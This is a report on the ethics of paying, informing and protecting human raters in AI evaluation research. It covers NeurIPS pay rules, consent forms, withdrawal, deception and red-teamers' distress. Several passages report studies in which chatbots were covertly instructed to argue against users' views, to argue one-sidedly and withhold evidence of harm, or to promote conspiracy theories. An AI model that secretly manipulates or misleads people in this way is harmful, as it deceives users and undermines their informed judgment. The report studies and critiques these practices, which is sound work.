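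For ethics review, NeurIPS defers to the authors' institution. If the institution has no formal process, authors can use an informal one, such as review by their peers. Informal review gives a small company some oversight, but colleagues have little power to stop a study.

A larger company can set up a stronger ethics review process, as a Partnership on AI case study of DeepMind describes. DeepMind already had an ethics committee with an outside chair that followed the protocols of an institutional review board. Those protocols were designed for studies that people could freely join and leave, and in which pay didn't depend on completing a task successfully. Paid work labeling or judging data did not meet these conditions, so DeepMind worked with Partnership on AI on separate guidelines and a dedicated review process.

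The Common Rule's definition of a human subject contains neither of these conditions, so DeepMind's difficulty was with the committee's protocols, not the law. But university boards could have the same difficulty with Prolific studies, where full pay normally depends on finishing the task and on the researcher's approval. A board that approves the consent form without checking the rules for rejecting work therefore misses one of the main ways a study can harm a rater.

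### Different standards for pay

Partnership on AI sets the highest pay standard in the table for most places. It asks for at least a living wage, which is enough for a decent standard of living where the worker is, based on city or state figures where these exist. Its current guidance, *AI is powered by data enrichment workers*, keeps this rule and tells companies to consider how long the task and any associated activities take.

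Yang and colleagues also begin with living wages, but fall back on the standards of the country where the requesting institution is based. They ask researchers to allow for time spent reading the task description, for slow internet connections and for errors in the task. They suggest partial pay for workers who complete, say, 90% of a task successfully.

Fairwork (2025), a project at the University of Oxford that assesses employers, sets a lower threshold in its AI principles. Workers must earn the local minimum wage, or the collectively agreed rate if that is higher, for every hour they work under any type of contract.

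Turkopticon's figure of $0.10 a minute comes to $6 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Turkopticon presented it as the least that many workers considered ethical in 2014, and reported that workers' ideas of fair pay ranged from $6 to $22 an hour. It would be a mistake to cite the figure today as the standard workers endorse.

Some ethics boards set their own minimum pay. Earlham College IRB's *Online Subject Pool Ethical Guidelines* (2021) require at least the minimum wage, prorated for the time a task takes. At the federal rate, a ten-minute survey would have to pay about $1.21. Because researchers tend to underestimate how long a survey takes, the board also tells them to have several students from outside the team complete it carefully before estimating its length.

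### Whose minimum wage does NeurIPS require?

The NeurIPS code requires researchers to respect the minimum hourly rate "in the region where the work is carried out". Prolific raters usually work where they live, so a rater in Leeds should receive at least the British minimum, wherever the researchers are based. A team with raters in five countries can apply each country's minimum or pay everyone the highest of the five.

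The checklist that authors attach to their 2026 papers has a different rule, although NeurIPS cites the code as its source. It requires that workers involved in "data collection, curation, or other labor" receive at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". The "data collector" could be the research team, which gathers the ratings, or the rater, since the same sentence describes workers as people involved in data collection.

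If "data collector" means the rater, the checklist and the code require nearly the same pay. Their wording still differs between "region" and "country", which matters in the United States because many states have a minimum wage above the federal one. If "data collector" means the research team, the two rules can conflict. An American team that recruits raters in Kenya would owe them the Kenyan minimum under the code and the American minimum under the checklist.

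As of April 2026, NeurIPS's separate instructions for filling in the checklist tell authors to pay at least the minimum wage "in your country", which suggests that the data collector is the research team. In *Pay crowdworkers minimum wage*, LaPlante, Ross and colleagues also tell researchers to use the minimum wage in their own location.

The code should probably take precedence, because NeurIPS cites it in the checklist as the source of the pay rule and repeats its wording in the 2026 handbook. The other two versions look more like careless paraphrases than deliberate changes. Until NeurIPS corrects them, a team can comply with every version by paying the higher of the raters' minimum and its own.

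### A study that paid £9 an hour

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tested whether chatbots offer comfort when users need practical help. For example, someone who has just lost their job and asks what to do first may get sympathy but no advice about claiming benefits. Ariel and Laban scored the 4,134 responses themselves and recruited two raters on Prolific to check whether other people could apply their scoring scheme. Each rater scored 191 responses and received £54 for an estimated six hours, or £9 an hour.

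Both authors work at Israeli institutions. If "the data collector" means the research team, £9 an hour has to be at least the Israeli minimum wage at the exchange rate of the day. Under the code, only the raters' location counts. British raters should have received more, since the UK adult minimum wage has been above £9 since 2022. For American raters, £9 would have been above the federal minimum but below that of states such as California. The same £54 payment could therefore comply with one version of the rule and break another.

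Ariel and Laban answered "Yes" to the checklist question of whether their research conformed to the NeurIPS code in every respect. Their justification gives the hourly rate and the platform, and states that the raters gave informed consent and that a departmental ethics committee approved the study. This is more than many papers disclose, but it omits the raters' country, so readers can't use it to check whether the pay complied with the code.

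The hourly rate also depends on the time estimate. Six hours for 191 responses allows less than two minutes each. In that time, the rater had to read a scenario and a chatbot's reply, give two or three scores and answer five more questions. Before they began, raters also had to study worked examples and pass a comprehension check. If a rater needed eight hours in total, the hourly rate was £6.75. NeurIPS does not ask authors how long raters took.

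Until recently, the conference asked for more precise figures on pay. Its 2021 checklist asked for the estimated hourly wage and the total spent on participants. The 2026 version asks only for "details about compensation (if any)", so an author could comply by reporting £3 per task without saying how long the task took. ICML (2024), the guidelines of another major machine learning conference, asked for both the hourly wage and the total. ACL Rolling Review also asks how authors estimated how long a task would take and why they consider the wage fair.

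### What papers disclosed from 2015 to 2022

Authors rarely reported payment or ethics review before conferences asked them to. Shmueli and colleagues found 703 papers that used crowdworkers among the 6,776 accepted at the conferences they surveyed. Of those 703, 122 (17%) mentioned payment and 14 (2%) mentioned review or exemption by an ethics board.

The survey counted a paper as reporting payment if it gave an hourly wage or an amount per task, or even if it only declared that the pay was ethical. Many authors who discussed money were more interested in what the dataset had cost them than in what workers earned per hour. Papers that reported payment rose from 4 of 59 in 2015 to 42 of 180 in 2020. No more than five papers in any year mentioned ethics review.

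To study what happened when conferences started asking about research ethics, Hawkins and Mittelstadt searched accepted papers at NeurIPS from 2018 to 2021 and at ICLR from 2018 to 2022 for terms such as "Mechanical Turk", "annotator" and "rater", and reviewed every match by hand. They kept the papers that had collected new data from crowdworkers, 143 at NeurIPS and 128 at ICLR. About 70% of these papers at each conference used crowdworkers for evaluation, so the results are particularly relevant to raters.

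The comparison papers also mentioned MTurk but came from two other fields, psychology (Springer journals, 2021) and human-computer interaction (the 2022 meeting of CHI, the field's leading conference).

| Papers using crowdworkers | Number | Mention payment | Mention ethics review | Mention consent | Mention demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 34 | 12% | 18% | 9% | 12% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 48 | 54% | 19% | 17% | 10% |
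| ICLR 2020 | 23 | 13% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| ICLR 2021 | 40 | 13% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| CHI 2022 | 66 | 74% | 42% | 41% | 62% |
| Springer psychology 2021 | 268 | 65% | 72% | 72% | 90% |

Payment reporting at NeurIPS rose from 12% (4 of 34 papers) to 54% (26 of 48) in the year the checklist arrived, an increase too large to attribute to chance. ICLR is a rough control group. Its new code came out in the same year but didn't require authors to report pay, and payment reporting there stayed at 13%. The NeurIPS checklist question therefore probably caused most of the increase.

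Ethics review barely changed at NeurIPS, from 18% to 19%, although the checklist included a question about that too. The wording may explain the difference. NeurIPS asked for links to approvals "if applicable", and a researcher who doesn't regard raters as human subjects can decide that the question doesn't apply. It is much harder for a researcher who has paid raters to argue that a question about their hourly wage doesn't apply.

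Consent reporting rose from 9% (three papers) to 17% (eight papers), which could easily be chance. The checklist's three questions about crowdworkers did not mention consent.

Authors do not always report ethics approval, even when they are required to. ICLR's code required it, yet only one of the 40 papers in 2021 mentioned it. Springer requires studies on human subjects in all its journals to include a statement of ethics approval or exemption. In 2021, 72% of the psychology papers mentioned ethics review, compared with 21% of the papers in Springer's AI journals. Since the policy was the same, the gap must come from the kind of research, the habits of the field or how strictly editors applied the rule.

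The kind of research partly explains why NeurIPS papers mention ethics review and consent less often than psychology papers. Of the psychology papers, 95% studied the participants' own behaviour, compared with 15% at NeurIPS. Among the 22 NeurIPS papers that did so, 45% mentioned ethics review and 45% mentioned consent, much higher rates than in the other NeurIPS papers. These rates are close to those of behavioural papers at CHI, but still well below psychology's.

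The NeurIPS figures are much lower without those 22 papers. Of the remaining 121, most of which used crowdworkers for evaluation, only five mentioned ethics review and two mentioned consent.

The comparison between fields is somewhat unfair to NeurIPS. Hawkins and Mittelstadt included papers when they were unsure whether the raters came from a crowdsourcing platform. Over 40% of the NeurIPS papers named no platform, and some of their raters may have been students or employees. The psychology and CHI samples contain only papers that mentioned MTurk, so every paper in them reported at least one detail about recruitment.

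Both audits also cover a period before the current rules. NeurIPS adopted its code after the last of these papers came out, so the figures can't show how many authors comply with it. Newer methods may make larger audits practical. Wielinga's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology tested whether language models could extract checklist compliance from NeurIPS papers, using human annotations as the standard. An automated audit would still need to judge the quality of the answers. For example, a program that only checked for an answer would count Ahmed and colleagues' "NA" on ethics review as a valid response.

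### What a missing disclosure proves

Researchers may have paid their raters well even if their paper doesn't mention pay. The jump at NeurIPS suggests that this was common. Researchers are unlikely to have greatly changed how they paid crowdworkers within a single year, so many authors in 2020 could probably have reported a wage but saw no reason to. Similarly, a paper may not mention ethics review because a board declared the study exempt and the authors didn't think the exemption was worth reporting.

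If a paper doesn't mention ethics approval or pay, that is still weak evidence of worse practice, because ethics approval and good pay make authors look responsible and take one sentence to report. Shmueli and colleagues cite Nangia and colleagues, who emphasised that they had ensured at least $15 an hour. A team that paid $3 an hour has more reason to leave the figure out. The inference is stronger for NeurIPS papers from 2021 onwards, because authors who left out pay had to read a direct question about it first.

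NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both tell authors not to name the reviewing institution in their submissions, since this could reveal who they are. But anonymity is not a good reason to leave out any mention of ethics review, because authors can still say that an ethics board approved the study and add the name later.

Disclosures can also mislead. Readers can't tell from a reported hourly rate whether it is based on measured times or an underestimate of task time, and the statement "participants gave informed consent" doesn't show what the participants knew. To judge these claims, readers need the consent page and the actual completion times.

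### Do checklists change conduct or only reporting?

The audits show that a checklist can change what authors report about pay, but not whether raters earned more. Nobody compared payments and working times before and after the checklist was introduced. A researcher could do this with platform records, but not with published papers alone.

Checklists plausibly improve conduct. ACL Rolling Review encourages authors to read its checklist early, saying that this will probably improve how they do their research. A team that knows it must report its hourly wage may well raise a low one before the study begins, especially if colleagues and future employers will read the paper.

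But many authors probably fill in the checklist when they submit, after the raters have finished. By then it's too late to add a warning or ask for consent. Researchers can still increase pay through a bonus, as Turkopticon recommends when a task runs longer than expected, but this costs money and someone has to check how long raters took.

The NeurIPS rules also give authors a reason to be vague. Answering "no" to the question about the code of ethics is generally not grounds for rejection, but it may amount to admitting a violation for which the conference can revoke the paper. An author who suspects that the pay was too low is safer answering "yes" and giving few details.

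The questions omit much of what matters to raters. A team could answer every question about pay and ethics approval truthfully and still reject good work for a poor reason. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) examined the requirements and trial tasks, some of them arbitrary, that requesters use to select workers and check their output. It found that requesters typically mention the workers behind a dataset only to blame them for bad data.

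Better documentation would help with some of this. Yang and colleagues point to CrowdWorkSheets, a 2022 proposal by Díaz and colleagues for documenting the people and decisions behind crowdsourced annotations. NeurIPS (2026) now requires datasets submitted to its evaluations and datasets track to include "Responsible AI" fields. These records are most useful to people who reuse a dataset, but they can also make poor treatment of workers easier to discover afterwards.

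Review before recruitment is more likely than conference review to protect a study's raters. Earlham's board can ask a team to raise raters' pay before anyone has done the work, and reviewers in DeepMind's separate process have a similar opportunity. A conference sees the study after the work is done, but it could ask authors to attach the consent page and report the median time raters took. Authors would then have to look at the real hourly rate while they could still pay raters any shortfall.

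## What must raters be told before they agree, and can they freely withdraw?

Where the Common Rule applies in full, researchers must inform people before they agree to take part. Section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) starts with a general requirement to give people the information that a reasonable person would want in order to decide. Researchers must present the most important points first, use language people can understand, and give them enough opportunity to consider the decision. They can't use a consent form to make people waive legal rights or to escape liability for negligence.

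### The elements of consent in a real form

The regulation then lists the basic elements of informed consent. A few, such as alternative treatments and compensation for injury, matter mainly in medicine. The rest fit rating tasks well, and a recent study shows how a team might cover or omit them. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) recruited 115 people on Prolific to each read one of 12 short stories written by Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and rate the story's creativity. The paper reproduces the consent page, which is only about 80 words long.

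| Element | What it means for a rating task | What the story study's form contains |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | That this is research, and what the team hopes to learn | A study title and the words "academic research", but no aim |
| Procedure | What raters will read, write or talk about | Read one story and rate it on a scale |
| Duration | A realistic time for the whole session, including instructions | About 5 minutes |
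| Risks | Foreseeable discomfort, such as upsetting output | Nothing |
| Benefits | Usually none for the rater, perhaps better AI systems for others | Nothing except the payment of £1.25 |
| Confidentiality | Who can see the ratings, any chats and the Prolific ID | A promise that answers are anonymous and confidential |
| Contact | Whom to ask about the study, and whom to ask about rights | One researcher's email address |
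| Voluntariness | That raters may refuse, or stop at any time, without penalty | "Yes" and "No" buttons, but nothing about stopping |
| Future use of identifiable data | Whether the team may remove identifiers and then reuse or share the data | A notice that the team may share anonymised data publicly |

The form describes the task and pay well, and its time estimate was accurate, with a median of 4.5 minutes. It is weaker on raters' rights. Sathya and colleagues write that the form explained the right to withdraw at any time without penalty, but the page they reproduce doesn't mention that right. Raters may have been told about it elsewhere, perhaps in the Prolific listing, but the paper's description of the form is still misleading.

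The promise of anonymity isn't quite right either, because the team collected Prolific IDs to pay people and removed them when it exported the data. Until then the answers were confidential but not anonymous. According to Prolific's *Participants' personal data*, the information researchers receive from the platform is personal data under UK law even when it doesn't directly identify anyone. The team also promises in the form that responses will be used only for academic research, which it can't guarantee once anyone can download the data.

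These gaps probably hurt no one in a five-minute study, but two more sentences would have fixed the most important ones: "An AI system wrote the story. You can stop at any time by returning the study on Prolific, but we only pay for completed submissions."

The Common Rule did not bind Sathya and colleagues, who work at Kyoto University and had approval from an ethics board. Even in the United States, a study like theirs would probably be exempt, and the consent elements in section 46.116 don't apply to exempt research. Federal rules therefore don't require a consent form for an exempt survey. Exempt "benign behavioral interventions" need participants' advance agreement, but the rules don't prescribe a consent form for that either.

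In practice, exempt studies on Prolific still need a consent page, because the platform asks for one and universities often do too. The checklist in Prolific's *Writing the study description and debriefing* has many of the same items as the federal list and also applies to companies. It also includes the criteria for accepting a submission, how to withdraw data, and contact details for the ethics committee if there is one.

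### What AI studies should also disclose

The federal list doesn't mention AI, so researchers have to decide what to disclose based on what a reasonable person would want to know. Most people would want to know if they were talking to a machine. They may also care who is paying for the study, whether their ratings or chats will train a model, and whether strangers could read what they wrote.

Researchers sometimes have a good reason to hide the use of AI. If raters had known that Gemini wrote the stories, some might have marked them down for that alone. But this only justifies delaying the disclosure until the end of the survey. The survey that Sathya and colleagues describe ends with questions about age and education, and neither the consent page nor the instructions mention AI. Prolific tells researchers who use generative AI to inform participants, and to recruit through its deception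 filter if informing them would affect the study. Its main concern is disturbing output that nobody has checked, which is a smaller risk with 12 finished stories than with a live chatbot.

The Common Rule doesn't list the funder among the elements of consent, though who funded a study can matter a great deal when it compares commercial products. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. A participant in a study like this could reasonably want to know whether one of the four companies had paid for it.

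If a study collects identifiable information, the regulation requires researchers to say whether they might remove the identifiers and then reuse or share the data without asking again. A team could meet this requirement with a line about "future research", and few raters would guess that this included training a company's chatbot. For blood and tissue samples, researchers must also tell people, where appropriate, that the samples may be used for commercial profit and whether they will get a share. The regulation has no similar requirement for conversations, although companies can profit from those too.

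Publishing chats is a much more serious step than publishing scores, because a transcript may include an employer's name or an account of an illness, even with the Prolific ID removed. A consent page for a live conversation should state whether the team will publish transcripts and whether someone will first check them for personal details.

### Do raters read the consent page?

Most online participants probably don't read consent forms. *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies* looked at seven studies with 7,378 people from three online panels. Between 6% and 8.9% of participants could plausibly have read the form, and 17.8% could have skimmed it. Only older people were more likely to read it.

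Parfenova, Niftulaeva and Carr found that 1,283 participants in communication studies spent an average of 35.4 seconds on the consent form. They spent no longer on long forms than on short ones, and readability made no difference. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, 35 seconds is enough for roughly 140 words. The average could include many people who clicked straight through, but it suggests that a researcher should put everything essential in the first 140 words. By this standard, the story study's short form has an advantage over a thorough two-page one.

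Better layout doesn't seem to help people read or understand consent forms. In *Seeking Ways to Inform the Uninformed*, Perrault and Keating (2017) randomly assigned 547 people to seven versions of a form, with changes such as more spacing, bullet points, bold type and diagrams, and found no significant differences in reading or comprehension. However, *Informed Consent for Online Research* tested six versions in an experiment with 576 people, and participants understood a highly interactive form significantly better.

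This suggests that raters should have to use the information they are given. For example, a team could ask "What happens to your pay if you stop halfway?" and explain the answer to anyone who gets it wrong. Sathya and colleagues asked only "Do you understand the task?" and ended the survey for anyone who clicked "No", so raters who wanted the £1.25 had a reason to click "Yes" even if they didn't understand.

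Researchers can also repeat the most important information after the consent page, as *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies* recommends. In a chatbot study, they could keep the instructions for stopping on screen throughout the conversation, when a rater is most likely to need them.

Raters can have good reasons to skip reading the consent form. An experienced rater has seen hundreds of similar forms, most of them for harmless surveys, and the study may fill up while they read. An unread form is still useful to raters, because they or an ethics board can later hold the researchers to the promises in it. But it's poor evidence that a rater knowingly accepted an unusual risk.

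### What it costs to stop

Consent forms often promise that people may "withdraw at any time without penalty". A rater could take this to mean that they can stop, that they will be paid for time spent, or that the researchers will delete their answers. On Prolific, raters can always stop, but payment and deletion are not guaranteed.

Prolific lets participants return a study while working on it, or after submitting it but before the researcher has reviewed it. They don't need a good reason, and losing interest is enough. Returning a study doesn't harm their account, whereas it could on MTurk, which kept a record of how often each worker abandoned tasks.

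Raters who withdraw normally lose the pay for the time they have already worked. In the 20-minute tenancy study, which pays £9 an hour, a rater who stops after 18 minutes would lose £2.70. The researcher loses nothing, because Prolific doesn't charge for returned places. The rater's loss grows with every minute worked, so someone who is upset in minute 18 will probably put up with two more minutes to get paid.

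According to Prolific's *Can I make partial payments to participants?*, researchers should pay for part of a study in some cases, such as when there is a technical fault on their side or a live study fails to find the participant a partner. They should pay at least £6 or $8 an hour, so £1.80 for 18 minutes. But Prolific tells participants that researchers aren't obliged to make partial payments, even for technical problems. When someone withdraws consent, Prolific asks the researcher to delete the data and doesn't mention payment. A rater who leaves because a page crashed therefore has a better claim to payment than one who leaves because the chatbot became abusive.

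Prolific advises researchers running studies with generative AI to let participants skip tasks without penalty (*How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?*). A rater could then skip an upsetting conversation, finish the others and receive the full reward instead of withdrawing from the study.

### Should researchers pay people who drop out?

The Common Rule requires that people be free to stop "without penalty or loss of benefits" to which they are otherwise entitled, but it doesn't specify whether someone who leaves halfway is entitled to any pay. Some ethicists argue that losing a payment isn't a penalty, because the person never earned it. Under the rule, researchers should also disclose the consequences of withdrawal when appropriate. Disclosure is nearly always appropriate on Prolific, where the main consequence is that raters aren't paid for the work they've already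 done.

In *To Pay or Not to Pay*, Benbunan-Fich (2023) argues against paying people who drop out of short online studies. People could abuse partial payment by consenting and leaving at once to collect a flat fee, or by idling if paid by the minute. An incomplete survey usually gives the researcher no usable data, so the money would go to people who contributed nothing, at the expense of those who finished. Dropouts can also ruin an experiment if more people leave one group than another. Benbunan-Fich cites Zhou and Fishbach, who had dropout rates of 20% to 30% in their own MTurk studies.

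These arguments are weaker for AI evaluation. A half-finished personality questionnaire may be useless, but a rater who has scored 150 of 191 chatbot responses has produced 150 usable scores. The analysis also depends on researchers paying fairly and describing the task fully beforehand. They can't do the latter with a live chatbot, and a rater may leave because the task turned out worse than described. Withholding pay might keep that person in the study and improve the data, but only because they would lose money by leaving.

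Paying participants by progress avoids most of the abuse. Benbunan-Fich describes a scheme in which participants earn 25%, 50% or 75% of the reward at set milestones, but considers partial payment impractical for studies of under an hour. Yet a form from the University of Tübingen's *Informed consent* page offers partial payment based on time to anyone who quits a reading experiment of about 10 minutes. Participants have to contact the researchers to get it, which probably deters people who only want an easy fee, but also some who deserve the money.

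Few universities give researchers clear instructions on paying crowdworkers. Benbunan-Fich checked the websites of 146 leading American research universities and found that 24 had guidance on crowdsourced participants and 13 set conditions for payment. Under Notre Dame's template, researchers could choose to pay nothing or part of the fee for unfinished work. Under Chicago's, they could decide the amount. A team that wants to pay for unfinished work will therefore rarely find a rule against it.

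### When researchers can no longer delete the data

Returning a study doesn't by itself delete a rater's answers. Prolific doesn't store what participants enter in an outside survey tool, so a rater who deletes their Prolific account may leave a full set of ratings on the researcher's server. Prolific asks researchers to delete the data of people who withdraw their consent, but a researcher may not treat every return as a withdrawal of consent. A rater who wants their answers deleted should message the researcher through Prolific and say so explicitly.

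The Common Rule's consent element on withdrawal covers stopping participation but doesn't mention deleting data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart also let people ask a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to erase their data in several situations. One is when they withdraw the consent on which its use depends and the controller has no other legal basis for keeping it. Prolific tells researchers that they are controllers of the data they collect through the platform, with their own duties to inform participants.

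Agreeing to take part in a study isn't the same as consenting to the use of data under the GDPR. A university may ask raters to agree to the study but rely on the public interest as its legal basis for using their data. If a rater then withdraws, the university isn't automatically obliged to erase anything. The law also makes an exception for scientific research if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, though removing one rater out of 300 would seldom do that.

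The GDPR stops applying once data is truly anonymous, and by then deletion is usually impossible because nobody can tell which answers belong to whom. The UK Data Service advises researchers to think about this in advance and explain it in the consent form. The Department for Education's *What to do if a participant withdraws consent* requires staff doing user research for the British government to delete raw data when someone withdraws, and forbids them to anonymise it in order to keep it.

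In the story study, Sathya and colleagues removed the IDs as soon as they exported the data. This was good for privacy, but a rater who changed their mind after that was probably too late to have their answers deleted. On the consent page, a team can promise to keep the IDs until a set date, such as two weeks after the session, and to delete answers on request until then. If the team plans to train a model on the chats, the date should fall before training starts, because deleting a conversation from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

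### Deception and debriefing

In some studies, researchers can't tell participants everything beforehand. They may give false information (deception) or leave out something important, such as the study's real purpose (incomplete disclosure). In either case, they usually owe participants a debriefing afterwards to explain what they withheld or misrepresented.

Under the Common Rule, an IRB can let researchers omit or change elements of consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise and doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must give people the missing information afterwards "whenever appropriate". Universities tend to be stricter. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) requires a debriefing that covers the hypothesis, how the researchers deceived people and why they needed to. For studies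 that last several sessions, the University of Oxford's *CUREC Approved Procedure* (2021) expects a debriefing at the end of the session in which the deception takes place, and researchers must justify any delay. Under Northwestern University's *Guidance for Research Involving Deception or Incomplete Disclosure*, the IRB may also require researchers to let people withdraw their data once they know the truth.

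Prolific asks participants in advance whether they are willing to take part in deceptive studies, and researchers may invite only those who agree. According to Prolific's *What are deception studies?*, participants can't tell which studies are deceptive. This is a sensible compromise, but someone who was thinking of marketing surveys when they agreed may not have expected a chatbot to secretly argue with them.

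The checklist in Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?* requires a full debriefing for everyone, including people who don't finish. Researchers can easily miss these people because they never reach the final page, but researchers can send them the debriefing through Prolific's messages.

Debriefing matters most when an AI has told people falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Models that argued for it raised belief substantially, and participants rated them as more informative than models that argued against it. Later corrections reversed the increase on average. This doesn't prove that every participant recovered, but it is good evidence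 that a debriefing should correct the specific claims as well as reveal the study's purpose.

A debriefing can't always undo what a study led people to do. In one experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Explaining the study to donors afterwards would not get their money back. If a study can change what people do outside it, researchers need to warn them more clearly at the start.

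### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

The hardest recent case is the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and invited people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. Another 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot throughout, and 632 used it until the final survey, when a second chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

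The team took email addresses from voter registration files in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited 4.97 million people, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Only the pilot tests used people from Prolific. Those who enrolled had not joined a research platform or told anyone in advance that they were willing to be deceived. Unlike most Prolific raters, they could leave partway through and keep what they had earned, because the team paid $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

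Participants consented at the start of the first survey. Velez and colleagues report that they disclosed the length of the study, the payments, the instructions for getting started and "the possibility of exposure to persuasive information". That last warning was honest and may have put some participants on their guard. But a reader could easily take it to mean political adverts or articles, and it didn't tell them that their assistant might have been secretly instructed to argue against them.

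The list of disclosures also omits who could read the conversations. The researchers had a dashboard that displayed transcripts and a system that alerted them to unsafe exchanges. They had also asked people who already used AI to bring a document, written by their usual assistant, that described their preferences. A reasonable person would want to know that researchers could read all this. The consent form may have covered it, but the paper doesn't say whether it did.

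Yale and Columbia both deemed the study exempt, but the paper doesn't give the exemption category. If it was benign behavioural interventions, the decision is debatable. Eight weeks is hard to call brief, and a warning about persuasive information may not amount to an agreement to be misled, depending on its exact wording.

The hidden arguments moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on support for a monthly payment of $1,500, and 40% of the group never encountered one. The open conversation moved opinion by 21 points. So the participants whom the researchers deceived most changed their views least. This does not fully answer objections to the deception, because people can mind being manipulated even when the manipulation fails, and the team could not have known the result beforehand.

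An earlier pilot within the same study is more troubling. In July, the team randomly assigned all 4,423 enrolled participants to one of two versions of a chatbot, each with hidden instructions about social media and mental health, and paid them to discuss the subject. One version gave a balanced account. The other argued that social media is good for mental health and was instructed not to volunteer any harms, though it had to drop the argument if a user seemed distressed, an important safeguard. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later. Eight weeks after the pilot ended, participants in that group were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

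Velez and colleagues report no debriefing. They may have debriefed participants without mentioning it, but their supplement describes the consent process, the moderation system and six departures from the original plan in detail. They had a reason to wait at first, because they planned to survey people again four weeks after the main survey and an explanation would have biased the answers. They cancelled the follow-up because the effect was so small. After that, they could have told participants what the chatbot had been doing, sent those in the pilot a balanced account of the evidence on social media, and offered to delete the conversations of anyone who objected.

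## What risks do raters face, and how should they be disclosed?

Researchers should tell raters about foreseeable risks before they agree to take part, and in AI evaluation those risks depend mostly on what raters read, write and reveal. Shmueli and colleagues list five ways in which language tasks can harm crowdworkers. Upsetting material can cause psychological harm, the work can expose sensitive information, and anonymous workers can be identified. Researchers may also recruit vulnerable people without knowing it, and game-like tasks may encourage addictive behaviour. The 2021 list predates the widespread use of chatbots for long conversations, so it leaves out the risks that chatbots will mislead raters, change their opinions or make them emotionally dependent.

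| Rating task | Main risks | What to tell raters beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring harmless text, such as answers about tenants' rights | Boredom, or believing a wrong answer | Some answers may be wrong |
| Scoring violent, sexual or hateful output | Distress, and unwanted memories afterwards | The type of content, its format and roughly how much there is |
| Red-teaming | Distress, and guilt or shame about what they wrote | The topics, and that raters must write hostile prompts themselves |
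| A single live conversation | Being misled or persuaded, or revealing personal details | The chatbot's possible errors, and who will read the chat |
| Conversations over several weeks | Attachment, and distress when access ends | The end date, and whom to contact about problems |

### Reading and writing harmful material

Even ordinary news can be distressing in large amounts. Shmueli and colleagues report that people annotating news broadcasts for the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, described intense irritation and nightmares about the work. The consortium then arranged stress-relieving activities for them. A rater who scores a chatbot's replies to violent requests may see worse material in a single session, and has to read it closely to judge it.

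Shmueli and colleagues consider psychological harm less likely when people write text than when they label or evaluate it. Red-teaming is an exception because testers write a hostile prompt, then read and score the reply. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that writing the prompts can itself be harmful. For example, a tester has to write like a white supremacist to find out whether a chatbot would help one. This can cause moral injury, which is guilt or shame after doing or witnessing something that violates one's own moral beliefs.

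Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not fully protect testers from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. Participants showed physical signs of stress even when the character communicated only by text, though less than when they could see and hear it.

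The paper argues by analogy with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and doesn't measure how red-teamers feel. It acknowledges that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

Kim, Lim and colleagues have since measured some of these effects in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026). They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who often face prejudice in hiring and dating. Participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots produce insulting stereotypes about people like themselves. Their distress rose sharply (Cohen's d of 1.08, where 0.8 is usually considered large), and they became less confident that other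 people valued their group. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the insults from the effect of a tiring task. The researchers measured distress immediately afterwards, which doesn't show how long it lasted, although nobody reported sustained distress. They also chose people the stereotype had already hurt. But they excluded applicants with certain trauma symptoms, so the five bad reactions came from people who had passed a mental health screening.

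Many participants also valued the work. Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and the study found that taking part gave people a sense of agency. Raters can find a task both worthwhile and distressing, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence that it is harmless.

### What content moderators' experience suggests

Research on content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, gives some idea of how long exposure to distressing material can affect people. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds had reviewed content showing child abuse. On questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)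 and 48.5% above the cut-off for depression.

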